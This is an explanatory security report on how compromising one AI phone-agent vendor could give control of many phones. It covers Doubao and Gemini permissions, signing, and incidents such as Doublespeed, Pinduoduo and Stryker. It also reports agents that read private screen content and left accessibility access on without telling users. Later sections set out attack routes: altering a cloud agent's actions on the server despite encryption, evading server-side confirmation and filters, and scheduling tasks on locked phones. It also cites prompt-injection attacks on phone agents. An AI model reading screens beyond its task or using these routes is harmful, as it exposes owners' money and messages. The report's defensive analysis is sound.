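# The risk that compromising one vendor gives control of many AI-operated phones

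## How a phone agent works and who can change what it does

A phone agent is an AI system that operates a phone's apps for the phone's owner by reading the screen and producing taps, swipes and text. If the owner wants a ride to the airport, the agent opens the ride app, types the destination, picks a car and stops before placing the order. Older voice assistants could control other apps only in ways the apps' makers had built in, such as starting a playlist. A phone agent uses the same buttons and text boxes as a person, so in principle it can work in an app whose maker hasn't added support for it.

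In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its Doubao assistant as a phone agent on the Nubia M153, a phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. In 2026 Google gave its Gemini assistant a similar ability on Samsung's Galaxy phones and its own Pixels.

One company, the agent vendor, normally supplies the agent to every phone that has it and keeps running and changing it after the sale. The phones on which a vendor's agent can act are that vendor's fleet. Someone who gained control of the vendor's servers, model updates or software signing keys might therefore gain control of the whole fleet without attacking each phone separately. How far that is true depends on where the agent's decisions come from and what lets it control other apps.

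### The loop

The agent works in a cycle, which Google sets out for app developers in Google's *Android Computer Control*:

1. The user gives a task, in speech or in writing.
2. The phone captures an image of the app's screen.
3. A model receives the image together with the task, and chooses one action, such as a tap at a certain point.
4. The phone carries out the action.
5. The screen changes, the phone captures it again, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent hands control to the user.

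The agent can take only a few kinds of action. A developer who writes as utzcoz examined the Android source code behind Google's version and found commands to launch an app, take a screenshot, tap, swipe, long-press, insert text and go back. A tap is a press and release at a pair of coordinates, and a swipe adds eleven small movements, 50 milliseconds apart, between the press and the release. The system waits two seconds after a tap, or three after an app launch, before it reports that the screen has settled. An agent that waits for this signal therefore spends 40 seconds of a twenty-tap task waiting.

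Long tasks go through the cycle many times. Nubia's launch text for the NaviX Ultra, the M153's successor, advertises tasks of several hundred steps that last tens of minutes (今报在线, *搭载豆包手机助手，努比亚NaviX Ultra 5499元起售*, 2026). They can continue while the phone is locked, and a time or a place can trigger them, so the owner is often not watching.

The model in step 3 can run on the phone or on the vendor's servers. Models that can navigate unfamiliar screens are mostly large, so vendors often keep them on servers. In that case, the phone sends the contents of its screen to the server and gets an action back. The phone has no information about what it will do next until the server replies.

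Public information only partly shows how Gemini and Doubao divide their work between the phone and the cloud. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini works in a virtual phone environment on the device, so the apps run there, but the model may run elsewhere. ByteDance has promised that Doubao does not store screen content in the cloud, but Doubao could still send it there for processing. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a viral video in which an M153 owner found a bank balance visible on other devices logged into Doubao. If the video was genuine, some of what the assistant saw had left the phone. Part of the newer phone's AI does run locally, since China's internet regulator lists a "Nubia Doubao" model among its registered on-device services, according to 虎嗅's *5999元买AI智能体，二代豆包手机值不值？* (2026).

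Agents can do some tasks without using the screen. Gemini first looks for a direct connection to the app, which lets it request a function by name, and uses the screen if there is none. The direct connection is faster and less prone to error, but the app's maker has to add support for it.

### Three sources of power on Android

On Android, an ordinary app cannot see another app's screen or press its buttons, so a phone agent needs extra access. It can get that access in three ways, which differ mainly in who has to agree.

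An accessibility service is a program that reads and operates the screen for people who cannot easily do so themselves, such as blind people. Any developer can write one, and it normally starts working when the user switches it on in the phone's settings. Android does not check why the user wants it, and makers of agents have used these services too. Sacks recounts a study of agents on six smartphones by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank attached to a media group. The agents used accessibility permissions to read private screen content and operate the phone without notifying the user. They could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the service off after the task, while others turned it on to hail a ride and left it on. The settings switch can therefore give the user less control than it appears to, at least when the assistant comes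 with the phone.

INJECT_EVENTS is a system permission that lets an app send touches and key presses to other apps as if a person had made them. Doubao holds this permission on the M153. Technical experts cited in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) said that phone makers typically reserve it for their own system components, and one compared the assistant to a part of the operating system. The phone maker has to build the permission in, because a user cannot grant it from a menu and a developer cannot get it by publishing an app in a store. ByteDance got it because ZTE cooperated, and it presents the assistant as something that other brands can also integrate (Yicai, *ZTE Launches First Phone Powered by ByteDance's Doubao AI Assistant*).

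ByteDance replied to critics that Doubao uses the permission only with the user's explicit consent and does not make payments or pass identity checks for the user. These are commitments about the assistant's behavior, but the permission itself does not distinguish a tap that scrolls a menu from one that pays a bill. The banks could not distinguish them either, which is one reason several large Chinese apps refused to run alongside the assistant within days of its release.

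Google built Computer Control, the newest of the three, specifically for agents. The assistant requests a session with the apps it will operate, and the system shows the user a permission dialogue. The user can allow access once or always, and a user who chooses "always" does not see the dialogue again. If the user agrees, the system runs those apps on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant can take screenshots and send input. Unlike INJECT_EVENTS, Computer Control has built-in limits on what the assistant can reach.

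An assistant needs the privileged permission ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL to request a session. Google intends this permission for assistants that the phone maker has preloaded. In Android's source code, utzcoz found that the system grants it only to software signed with a certificate it already recognises. This excludes most agent developers, although an EU decision on opening Android to other agents may allow more of them to qualify.

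### What a digital signature proves

Android uses digital signatures to determine which software may hold its strongest permissions and which updates a phone accepts. A company that signs software has a secret number, called the signing key, and a linked public number. To sign a file *m*, the company computes a hash *H*(*m*), a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does. It then combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature *s*. The phone computes *H*(*m*) itself and uses the public number to test whether *s* matches the hash. Anyone can run this test, but nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes it without the signing key.

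A valid signature therefore proves that someone with access to the signing key signed the file, and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the code is harmless or that the company's engineers reviewed it, and it does not identify the person who used the key.

Android checks an app's signature whenever the app is updated. It accepts the new version only if it was signed by the installed version's signer or by a successor that signer has designated. The new version keeps the old one's permissions, so an agent that holds ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL still holds it after a correctly signed update, and the phone does not prompt the owner again.

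The app's signature covers only the software on the phone, not what the vendor's servers send back while the agent is working. An encrypted connection can let the phone verify that it is connected to the vendor's server, but not which model is running there or what instructions that model has been given.

### Who can change the agent

A vendor can change what its agent does through three control channels: the cloud backend, model updates and signed software updates. The cloud backend's servers receive screen content and return the next action, so a change there takes effect the next time the phone sends its screen content. A model update changes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) or its instructions and settings, and can do so without changing the app on the phone. A signed software update replaces the agent's program on the phone, including any checks the vendor built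 into it.

Both vendors have openly changed the reach of their agents since release. Google launched Gemini's task automation in February 2026 with a handful of apps and had expanded it to more than 40 by the summer, according to Google (2026). Computer Control can operate apps that their makers have not adapted for it, but it also lets an assistant be limited to fewer apps, so the list of more than 40 reflects Google's choice about Gemini rather than a limit of the phone.

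ByteDance's change was more abrupt. In the week the NaviX Ultra went on sale, the company published a protocol that lets app makers declare whether they accept screen automation. For the first 30 days, the agent would stay out of other companies' apps unless they had agreed. After that, according to 智东西's *5999元，努比亚“二代豆包手机”首发深度体验，Agent Phone成了？* (2026), it could enter any app that had not objected. The vendor's rule would thus change what the agent does on every one of these phones on a set date, without requiring anything from their owners.

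The vendor is not the only party with a hand on the agent:

- The phone maker decides which assistant to preload and which system permissions it gets, and ships the operating-system updates for its phones.
- The platform, meaning the operating system and the company that maintains it, defines the permissions and the dialogues in which users grant them. In Android's code, utzcoz found even the consent dialogue for Computer Control behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of the system on or off.
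- The app store delivers new versions of the agent's app, and can hold them back or remove the app.
- The cloud host owns the machines on which the backend runs, if the vendor does not run its own.

The makers of the apps that an agent operates cannot alter the agent, but they can block it from their apps. When M153 owners had Doubao open WeChat, WeChat logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. WeChat denied deliberately targeting the assistant and suggested that its ordinary security controls had caused the logouts.

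The number of companies that fill these roles varies by phone. On a Pixel, Google is the vendor and the phone maker, runs the platform and the usual app store, and hosts its own servers. On a Galaxy, Samsung makes the phone and Google fills most of the other roles. On the Doubao phone, ZTE supplies the hardware and adapts the system to it, while ByteDance supplies the model and the agent, according to DoNews' *中兴手机辟谣“卖身”，倪飞的下一张牌不能只有豆包* (2026). ZTE also does part of what Google does elsewhere, because China blocks Google's services and Chinese manufacturers run their own app stores and system services on top of the open-source version of Android.

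### How far the two products have spread

Published figures are mostly for phones sold or phones eligible for an agent, rather than phones on which the agent is active.

The M153 was an engineering prototype for developers and enthusiasts. Supply-chain sources cited in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly developing second gen AI phone for 2026* (2025) put the release at about 30,000 units, and it sold out on the first day. Fewer are probably in regular use. According to 虎嗅's *「豆包二代手机」幕后* (2026), second-hand prices fell after the big apps blocked the assistant, and the remaining users are mostly enthusiasts.

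The NaviX Ultra, on sale since 16 September 2026 for 5,999 to 7,499 yuan, is a mass-market product. *第二代豆包手机开售，黄牛价从加价千元跌至原价* (陈, 2026) reports more than 395,000 reservations on the shopping site JD.com alone. Reservations are a weak measure of demand, because they are free and most versions were still in stock half an hour after the sale opened. 虎嗅 reports that sales passed 100 million yuan in the first second, or roughly 13,000 to 17,000 phones at those prices.

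Production figures give a rough upper limit on how many of these phones could be in use in the early months. A former ByteDance employee gave 虎嗅 a figure of 300,000 to 500,000 units for the first run, while DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026) puts the stock at around 200,000. ZTE confirmed to an investor in October that sales had started but gave no unit figure, according to 新浪财经's *中兴通讯：全球首款AI智能体手机努比亚NaviX Ultra* (2026). Doubao's chat app has 382 million monthly users, but they are not included here because the app does not give ByteDance's agent system-level control of their phones.

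The available information on Gemini is about eligibility. 9to5Google's *Gemini Intelligence brings gen UI widgets, Gboard ‘Rambler’ to Android* records that task automation reached the Galaxy S26 and the Pixel 10 in March 2026, at first for adults in the United States and South Korea. Google extended it to the United Kingdom, India and Japan on 10 November. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by then Google's wider package of Gemini features covered the Pixel 10 and 11, the Galaxy S26 and Samsung's newest folding phones, with a first Motorola model to follow. Samsung usually sells tens of millions of Galaxy S phones a year worldwide, so the eligible phones probably number at least in the millions, well above any estimate for Doubao.

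Gemini can act on fewer phones, because the owner has to use a personal Google account and give the Google app permission for screen automation. The owner can choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". The number of owners who have chosen "Always allow" is unknown, but it would be the closest measure of how many devices Gemini can start a task on without asking for permission again. That number is likely to grow, since McCullough (2026) announced in *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* that Google would bring the same features to watches, cars, glasses and laptops.

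## What counts as a fleet-scale compromise

A fleet-scale compromise is an event in which someone gains control of many phones by misusing something that one vendor holds. An event has to meet three conditions to count:

1. The control is unauthorised.
2. It comes through something the vendor holds, such as its servers, its signing key or its employees' access to either.
3. Its cost to the attacker barely grows with the number of phones.

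Control here means the ability to change what the phones do. An attacker who makes the phones send new screenshots has control of them, even if the owners notice nothing. Copying screenshots already stored on a vendor's servers is a serious data breach, but it isn't control because it doesn't change what the phones do.

The condition about cost comes from a distinction in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of online crime. Scalable attacks cost almost the same however many users they reach, while targeted attacks take effort for each user. A simple formula for the cost of attacking *n* phones is

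*C*(*n*) = *F* + *c* × *n*

where *F* is the one-off cost of getting in and *c* is the extra cost of each phone. Suppose that breaking into a vendor costs $1 million and that its fleet has 400,000 phones. If *c* is close to zero, the attacker pays $2.50 per phone and makes a profit by stealing $5 from each. An attacker who has to spend $50 of effort on every phone would lose money on the same thefts, and would need to find richer victims.

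A thief who watches someone enter a PIN and then steals their phone has complete control of that phone. This is not a fleet-scale compromise, because the thief would have to steal each additional phone separately and no vendor has been compromised.

A flaw that many phones share is harder to classify. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried seven attacks on five open-source phone agents, including one that used on-screen text too faint for a person to see. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six. The attacks need a malicious app on the victim's phone, and the researchers excluded attacks on the agent's supply chain or the model behind it. An attacker could still reach many phones with little effort by hiding the malicious code in a popular app, but the agent's vendor would keep control of its servers and updates and could use them to send out a fix. The main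 reason to treat a fleet-scale compromise separately is that the attacker may control the channel that would normally deliver the fix.

Accidents don't count either. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, but nobody gained control of them.

The definition sets no minimum number of phones, and it counts the phones an attacker could control rather than the ones the attacker uses. Someone who breaks into a vendor's servers and reads one journalist's messages has compromised the fleet, because controlling another phone would take almost no extra work.

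### The Doublespeed hacks

The closest existing example involves a phone farm, a bank of real phones that a company operates to make automated accounts look like people. Doublespeed, a San Francisco startup founded in 2025, uses one to fill TikTok with AI-generated influencers who promote its clients' products. It raised $1 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose page about the company, *Automating Attention*, lists four employees. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that Doublespeed's website said its software gets around social networks' attempts to detect automated accounts by imitating natural use on physical devices. AI produces the accounts and posts, and a person does the last 5 percent of the work.

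A hacker says he told Doublespeed about a vulnerability in its systems on 31 October 2025. About six weeks later, he still had access to the company's backend, including its phone farm, and he went to 404 Media. The site reported that he had been able to take control of more than 1,000 phones. Doublespeed did not respond to its request for comment.

According to the hacker quoted in IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans*, ordinary PCs that he called managers control the phones. He said the backend showed which phones were in use, which manager and TikTok accounts each phone had, and which tasks were waiting. It also showed the passwords for the company's proxies, the relay servers that disguise where a phone is connecting from, and a link for controlling each manager's phones.

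To prove his access, the hacker took over one phone's camera and produced a picture that seemed to show the phone in a rack with others. He also supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. 404 Media found that about 200 of them were advertising products, mostly without disclosing it. He thought he could have used the accounts, either by operating the phones directly or by adding tasks to the queue, but said he hadn't tried. The public evidence therefore shows that he controlled one phone and had access to the system that ran about 1,100. It is safe to infer that he could have controlled the rest, since the backend offered the same kind of link for all of them.

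A few months later, in April 2026, a hacker got into one of Doublespeed's backend systems and tried to make the AI influencers post memes calling a16z the "antichrist", according to screenshots described in 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. Tech & Business' *Hacker breaches A16Z-backed AI startup Doublespeed* reports that co-founder Zuhair Lakhani confirmed the incident. The two hacks do not seem to have hurt the company much. Dellinger (2026), in *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism*, found Lakhani still promoting the business in July and happy to play up its dystopian image.

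The December hack meets all three conditions. The hacker had no permission, he came in through the company's backend, and controlling a second phone would have taken one more click. The hack also resembles an attack on a phone agent more closely than most server hacks do. Software was operating real phones, in other companies' apps, with accounts already logged in, and it took its tasks from one central queue. Doublespeed has not said whether an AI model chooses the individual taps, so its software may not be a phone agent in the strict sense. The distinction would have mattered little to an attacker, who could have added a task to the queue and let the software work out the taps.

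A company's own rack of phones is still a poor guide to what would happen with consumers' phones. Doublespeed's phones held accounts for invented people. The same degree of control over a consumer's phone would do far more harm, because it would expose a bank app, years of private messages and contacts who trust the owner. Consumers' phones are probably harder to take over, though. Doublespeed owned both the phones and the PCs attached to them, and could remove any protection that got in the way of automation. On a Pixel or a Galaxy, Gemini has to work within Android's limits and can operate apps only if the owner has allowed it. Recovery would also differ, because Doublespeed could walk over to its rack and unplug it, while a vendor could not do that with hundreds of thousands of customers' phones.

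The ease of the first hack is also weak evidence of how easily larger vendors could be hacked. The hacked company had four people and left a reported flaw open for six weeks, while Google and ByteDance have large security teams. The hack is more useful for understanding what follows a break-in than for estimating how likely one is.

### When the company itself is the source

Doublespeed was the victim of its hackers. In two older cases, the company with access to the phones was apparently responsible for the misuse.

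Pinduoduo is one of China's largest shopping apps, with more than 750 million monthly users in 2023. *I've never seen anything like this*, a CNN investigation by Gan, Xiong and Liu published that year, reported that the app had been breaking into its own users' phones. A current employee told them that the company had set up a team of about 100 engineers and product managers in 2020 to find flaws in Android and exploit them for profit. At first the team targeted only users in rural areas and small towns, where the company thought it was less likely to be exposed.

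Three security firms examined a late February 2023 version of the app for CNN. Sergey Toshin, the founder of Oversecured, one of the firms, found that it exploited about 50 vulnerabilities, most of them in the code that phone makers add to Android. These let it access contacts, calendars, photos, notifications and chats without the user's consent, and change system settings. It could also stop the user from uninstalling it. Check Point Research, another of the firms, found that the app could update itself without an app store's review.

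The security company Lookout found that at least two versions of the Pinduoduo app used a flaw in Android to gain extra privileges, then downloaded code from a site the developer had chosen and ran it with those privileges (Krebs on Security, 2023). Pinduoduo could therefore decide after installation what the code on the phone would do. It could exploit flaws in the phones of all its users because it already had an app on them and a way to update it.

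The evidence of misuse is strong. Bloomberg's *Pinduoduo App Malware Detailed by Cybersecurity Researchers* (2023) reports that Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, also found malicious code in versions of the app from a Chinese app store. Google suspended the app from its store in March. Pinduoduo rejected what it called speculation that the app was malicious, but two experts told CNN that an update on 5 March had removed the exploits, and an anonymous employee said the team was disbanded two days later. Company insiders told CNN that the exploits were used to spy on users and competitors, allegedly to boost sales. The claim about the choice of rural users rests on the anonymous employee alone. It is unknown how many of the app's 750 million users had their phones exploited.

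A dishonest agent vendor would already have much of the access that Pinduoduo's team spent years trying to get. Pinduoduo had to exploit flaws in Android to see into other apps, whereas ByteDance's assistant can operate them through a permission that the phone maker built in.

The other case dates from July 2009, when Etisalat, a state-controlled phone company in the United Arab Emirates, urged its BlackBerry customers to install an upgrade. The Independent reported that Etisalat had more than 145,000 BlackBerry customers, and hundreds complained that the upgrade drained their batteries. Etisalat said the software improved the handover between 2G and 3G coverage. Research in Motion (RIM), the Canadian company that made the BlackBerry, replied that outside software could not change how the phone handled the network. The National's *Blackberry maker questions Etisalat software upgrade* reported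 that RIM considered the upgrade a surveillance program that sent received messages to a central server. A security executive cited in ABA Journal's *BlackBerry Users in United Arab Emirates Installed Update Containing Spyware* said it was designed to copy e-mail to two addresses at Etisalat.

Telecom Africa's *Etisalat Denies BlackBerry Upgrade Was Spyware* (2009) reports that an Etisalat vice president still insisted the software was a network patch. RIM's account is more credible because RIM had built the phones, knew what a patch could do to them, and traced the program to SS8, an American company that sells interception software. RIM also offered its users an update to remove the program, which it could do because Etisalat controlled only one of the ways to install software on the phones.

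Customers had to agree to install the upgrade, so Etisalat probably got it onto fewer than 145,000 phones. The case still meets the cost condition, because customers did the installing and prompting one more customer cost Etisalat almost nothing.

### Unauthorised by whom?

Whether these two cases count depends on whose authorisation matters, the maker's or the user's. RIM used the word in both senses. It said the software was not a "RIM-authorised upgrade", meaning that the maker had not approved it. In a statement quoted by the news agency AFP, it also said the software could enable "unauthorised access" to information on the phone, meaning access that the user had not approved.

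Defining "unauthorised" as "against the vendor's will" makes a compromise easier to identify. Investigators can usually find out whether a company approved a change, but millions of users will not all agree about it, and most of them accept terms they have not read. The narrower definition also limits the term to break-ins, which a security team can work to prevent. If every unwelcome update counted as a compromise, the term would cover many ordinary disputes between software companies and their customers.

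The user's will is still the better test. The phone belongs to the user, and so do the messages and money that someone can reach through it. A user whose chats are copied loses the same thing whether a stranger or the vendor's own management ordered the copying. The phone also accepts any correctly signed update, whoever ordered it. If the definition left out the vendor's own misconduct, a defence could look complete while depending entirely on the vendor's honesty, and such a defence would not have protected Pinduoduo's users.

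Control is unauthorised if it makes a phone do something its owner has not agreed to, and an agreement the vendor obtained with a false description does not count. Etisalat's customers agreed to better network coverage, so they had not agreed to surveillance. Pinduoduo bypassed the permission dialogues in which its users could have refused. By contrast, ByteDance published its plan to let its agent into more apps after 30 days, so an owner who disliked the change could find out about it and stop using the agent. Some app makers may resent the plan, but the agent would still be carrying out tasks that the phone's owner had set.

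This leaves a grey area. In the Chinese study of six smartphones, for example, agents read private screen content without notice. If an agent had to read the screen to finish a task, the owner had agreed to something close to that, but not to the vendor keeping the passwords it saw for its own purposes. It can be hard to tell from outside which is happening.

A compromise can also be legal and still count as unauthorised. In 2020 the French police copied the data on phones that EncroChat sold for encrypted messaging. The English Court of Appeal's *A, B, D & C -v- Regina* (2021) describes how the police loaded an implant onto EncroChat's servers in Roubaix, which sent it to every EncroChat phone in the world as an apparent update. The implant first sent the police everything stored on the phone, typically a week of messages, and then collected new messages as users wrote and received them.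 The court accepted that all this was lawful in France. It was still a fleet-scale compromise by the definition used here, because neither the users nor the company had agreed to it.

### Four sources

A fleet-scale compromise can start with an outside attacker, an insider, a government or the company itself.

| Case | Phones within reach | Source | Did the company with access to the phones agree? |
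|---|---|---|---|
| Doublespeed, 2025 | About 1,100 | Outside attacker | No |
| EncroChat, 2020 | All of the company's phones | Government | No |
| Pinduoduo, 2023 | Unknown share of over 750 million | Company | Yes |
| Etisalat, 2009 | At most about 145,000 | Company, perhaps for the government | Yes |

None of these cases began with an insider, meaning an employee who misuses access against the employer's wishes. An insider does not have to break in, so the fixed cost *F* in the formula can be very low. A lone insider also has few people to keep quiet, whereas a company that attacks its own users usually needs a team, and any member can talk. One Pinduoduo employee did, but only after the team had been at work for about three years and outside researchers had found the code.

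Governments can compromise a vendor's phones with or without its cooperation. To a vendor that isn't cooperating, the operation looks like any other break-in, except that the attacker has a court order and a large budget. The French police did this to EncroChat, and Australia's police did something similar to Ghost, another encrypted phone service. Ghost's administrator regularly sent out software updates, which officers altered to infect the phones, according to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP Operation Kraken charges alleged head of global organised crime app*, published in September 2024. Ghost had 376 active phones in Australia at the time, and the police say the operation helped them intervene in 50 threats of death or injury.

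A government can also order the vendor to cooperate. Etisalat may be an example, but the sources differ on who was responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *UNITED ARAB EMIRATES* (2009) describes a program that gave the state-controlled company access to its customers' phones. Index on Censorship (2010) says the government encouraged customers to install the program so that officials could read their e-mail. No order has come to light, and the state may not have needed one because it controls the company.

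The source of a compromise determines which of the vendor's internal safeguards work. For example, a rule that two employees must approve every software release would stop an insider acting alone, or an outsider who had stolen one employee's password. It would not stop a decision by the vendor's management, or a court order that management obeyed, because both employees would be following instructions. A phone's owner needs protection that the vendor cannot switch off in those cases.

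When a compromise begins also depends on who is responsible. An outsider isn't authorized to access the vendor's servers, so the compromise begins when the outsider gets in. Owners have agreed to give the vendor some control over their phones so it can run and update the agent. A compromise by the vendor therefore begins when it first secretly misuses that control, which may be much harder to date.

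### What an attacker could do with many phones at once

Most of what an attacker could do to one phone would happen more often if they controlled 400,000. But some harms depend on many phones acting together. No attacker is publicly known to have caused such harms through a consumer phone agent, so what follows is mostly inference from what agents can do and from attacks on other systems.

The most obvious fleet-scale attack is to send payments from many phones at once. A bank can investigate one strange transfer and may recover the money, but an attacker could take $20 from each of 400,000 phones within a few minutes. That would total $8 million, and many owners would not immediately notice such a small payment. Phone agents are well suited to this because they can start tasks at a set time while the phone is locked. The attacker could also make every phone buy the same thinly traded share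 or cryptocurrency, then sell their own holdings as the price rises, which would be pointless with a single phone.

The obstacles to theft include the bank's own fingerprint or PIN check and the need to recruit thousands of accounts to receive the money, which takes more work as the theft grows. ByteDance's promise that Doubao makes no payments would not be an obstacle, because it would not bind an attacker who controlled the agent.

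An attacker who controls a phone can message the owner's contacts without the owner's fingerprint. People who get an odd message from a friend can check with someone else who knows the friend. But if the attacker controls many phones in the same town or workplace, that person's phone may have sent a similar message, and the attacker may also write the reply. A false report that a bank is failing, or that a polling station has closed, would be far more convincing from five relatives than from one stranger. The April 2026 attack on Doublespeed was a crude attempt at this kind of coordination, but Doublespeed's accounts belonged to invented people whose followers did not know them.

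An attacker who controls one phone can collect the login codes that banks, e-mail providers and employers send to its owner, while one who controls a fleet can collect everyone's codes and look for the most valuable accounts. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that a targeted attacker needs to be able to identify valuable victims from outside. Control of a fleet would remove that requirement, because the attacker could search the phones for a hospital's network administrator or a minister's assistant. This kind of collection has partly happened. EncroChat's implant copied messages from phones all over the world, and Pinduoduo's exploits gave it access to notifications, where login codes often appear, though the researchers did not report that Pinduoduo collected codes.

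In 2026, attackers used a remote-management tool to wipe devices en masse at the medical technology company Stryker. A phone agent is less suited to this because Android usually requires the owner's PIN to erase a phone. An attacker who controlled only the agent might have to delete photos, messages and files app by app, which could still do lasting damage to anyone without a backup. A person who loses the use of one phone can borrow another to call the bank and can get help from a shop the same day. If several hundred thousand people lost the use of theirs on the same morning, many would be unable to receive the codes they needed to get back into their accounts, and they would all be asking the same few companies for help.

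## Taking over the vendor's servers

The cloud backend is the most direct of the three control channels. While an agent is working, the phone receives each action from the vendor's servers and carries it out within seconds. An intruder who can alter those actions doesn't have to put malware on the phone, publish a new version of the agent or steal the vendor's signing key. The software on the phone stays as the vendor signed it, so a virus scan would find nothing wrong.

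This route exists only if the agent's model runs on the vendor's servers, an arrangement that also has drawbacks for the vendor. Yi, Hu and colleagues write in *EcoAgent* that mobile systems with several cooperating agents run mostly in the cloud, which makes them slow and costly. They propose dividing the work between the phone and the server.

### What the server sends

The Chinese technology company Alibaba rents out a model called GUI-Plus that reads screenshots and chooses actions, and it publishes the format of the messages sent to and from the model. Doubao's and Gemini's formats may differ, but any agent that uses a cloud model has to exchange much the same information. In Alibaba's format, the program that controls the phone sends the task, the latest screenshots, a written summary of earlier steps, and a list of the actions the model may choose. The model returns a one-line description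 and a command, such as a tap at the point (789, 280) on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. The program converts the point to the phone's real screen size before it taps.

In one of Alibaba's examples, a user wants today's price at a Sheraton hotel in Jinan. The model closes a pop-up in a travel app, taps the search bar, taps the city field and types "Jinan". An intruder could make the phone type something else by changing one word in the last reply. The program can check that a reply is in the right format, but it can't determine from a pair of coordinates whether the button there searches for a hotel or pays for one.

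The model can choose from eleven actions on a phone. One asks the user to deal with a window that is blocking the agent, and another ends the task and reports success or failure. The server's replies therefore determine when the user gets involved and what the user is told afterwards. An intruder could leave out the request for help and report success after the agent had done something else.

ByteDance has promised its users that Doubao will need a second confirmation for six kinds of high-risk operation, including financial transactions and irreversible actions. This promise appears in *Doubao Phone* (2025), an English translation of ByteDance's security white paper by Phala, a secure-computing company. The list of operations does not specify whether the phone or the server decides that an action is high-risk. If the server decides, an intruder there could label a payment as harmless, whereas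 a limit enforced on the phone would still apply.

### What different levels of access allow

A large vendor runs many servers with different functions, and an intruder who gets into one doesn't automatically control the rest. A server that runs the model, for example, handles only the phones whose requests are sent to it. To reach every phone, the intruder needs to take over something that all the servers depend on, such as the system that installs their software or a gateway that every reply passes through.

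An intruder who can only read the traffic sees whatever the agents see, such as chats, addresses and bank balances. This is a data breach, but it doesn't give the intruder control of the phones. ByteDance tries to limit the damage by replacing account and device numbers with pseudonyms in some requests, and by masking identifying details before they reach the model. These measures would make it harder to look up a particular person, but an intruder who got the screenshots before the masking could often read the owner's name in them.

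Someone who can also change the replies can take over tasks in progress. Suppose an owner asks the agent to order lunch. The intruder could let it place the order, add twenty steps in a messaging app, and then have it report that lunch is on its way. Because the phone sends a new image after each step, the vendor's model could work out the extra steps and correct its mistakes. The limits built into Computer Control should make this harder with Gemini than with Doubao.

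Access is most dangerous when it lets the intruder start tasks, because the owner doesn't have to be using the agent. Whether an intruder can do this from the backend depends on where the vendor keeps scheduled tasks. If the server keeps the schedule and wakes the phone when a task is due, an intruder could add a task for every phone, much as the Doublespeed hacker could have added tasks to that company's queue. If the phone keeps the schedule and contacts the server only when a task is due, the intruder has to wait until then.

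Locked phones may be another obstacle. ByteDance says that when someone calls on Doubao while the phone is locked, it requires authentication before doing anything highly sensitive. If the phone itself makes this check, including for scheduled tasks, it would hinder an attack at night, when owners are least likely to notice.

### Why encryption does not help

In theory, ByteDance protects the connection between phone and server well. The phone and server first prove their identities to each other (mutual authentication), then set up an encrypted channel. They also agree on a one-time key for each session, which the phone uses to encrypt private data a second time. ByteDance says it destroys the key and the data once the model has replied.

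These measures protect against someone between the phone and the server, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi. When the server chooses an action *a*, it encrypts *a* with a key *k* that only the server and the phone have, and sends the result, *E*(*k*, *a*). The phone decrypts the message and checks that nobody altered it on the way. Without the key, the Wi-Fi operator can't read the message or replace it with a valid one for a different action *b*.

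An intruder on the server can read the screenshot without breaking the encryption, because the server must decrypt it for the model to choose an action. The intruder can then replace the chosen action *a* with *b* before the server encrypts its reply. The server sends *E*(*k*, *b*), and the phone's check succeeds because the message did come from the vendor's server and nobody altered it on the way. Mutual authentication also succeeds, because the phone is connected to the real server, which has the real credentials.

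The second layer of encryption does leave an intruder fewer places to attack. Large services often remove the outer layer at the edge of their network and pass the contents on internally. An intruder at the edge of ByteDance's network would find the private data still encrypted, and would have to get further in to read it. ByteDance also filters its models' inputs and outputs to catch malicious instructions and actions that stray from what the user wanted. The filter might stop a manipulated model, but it would miss replies that an intruder changed after filtering.

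None of this lets the phone verify what software the server is running. ByteDance runs key services in containers that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. As of the 2025 white paper, it was still building remote attestation, which would let a server prove to a phone which software it runs.

### The Stryker attack

No takeover of a consumer phone agent's backend is publicly known. But attackers have often taken over remote-management tools, which let an administrator configure, update or wipe many devices from one console. Like phone agents, these tools use a central server to send commands that the devices carry out.

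The largest recent case is the attack on Stryker, a medical technology company with 56,000 employees in 61 countries. Stryker managed its employees' computers and phones with Intune, Microsoft's cloud-based remote-management tool. Intune includes a command to wipe a device, for when an employee loses a laptop or leaves the company.

On 11 March 2026, attackers used this command against the whole company. A source familiar with the attack told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account, the most powerful kind in Microsoft's business systems. The source said they then wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC (1:00 to 4:00 a.m. in Michigan). Fixed Intel's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed* also includes the source's description of the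 attack.

The average rate was

80,000 ÷ (3 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 7.4 devices per second

At that rate, a technician who took ten minutes to notice the attack and block the account would have lost more than 4,000 devices.

The attackers gave a much higher figure. Handala, a group that the security company Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on the day of the attack. The group called the attack retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. The larger number has since spread, and *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, repeats it as fact in one passage.

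The lower figure is more believable, although it comes from a single anonymous source. It works out at about 1.4 devices per employee, while Handala's figure works out at about 3.6. Handala also had a reason to exaggerate, and investigators found no sign of the 50 terabytes of data it claimed to have stolen.

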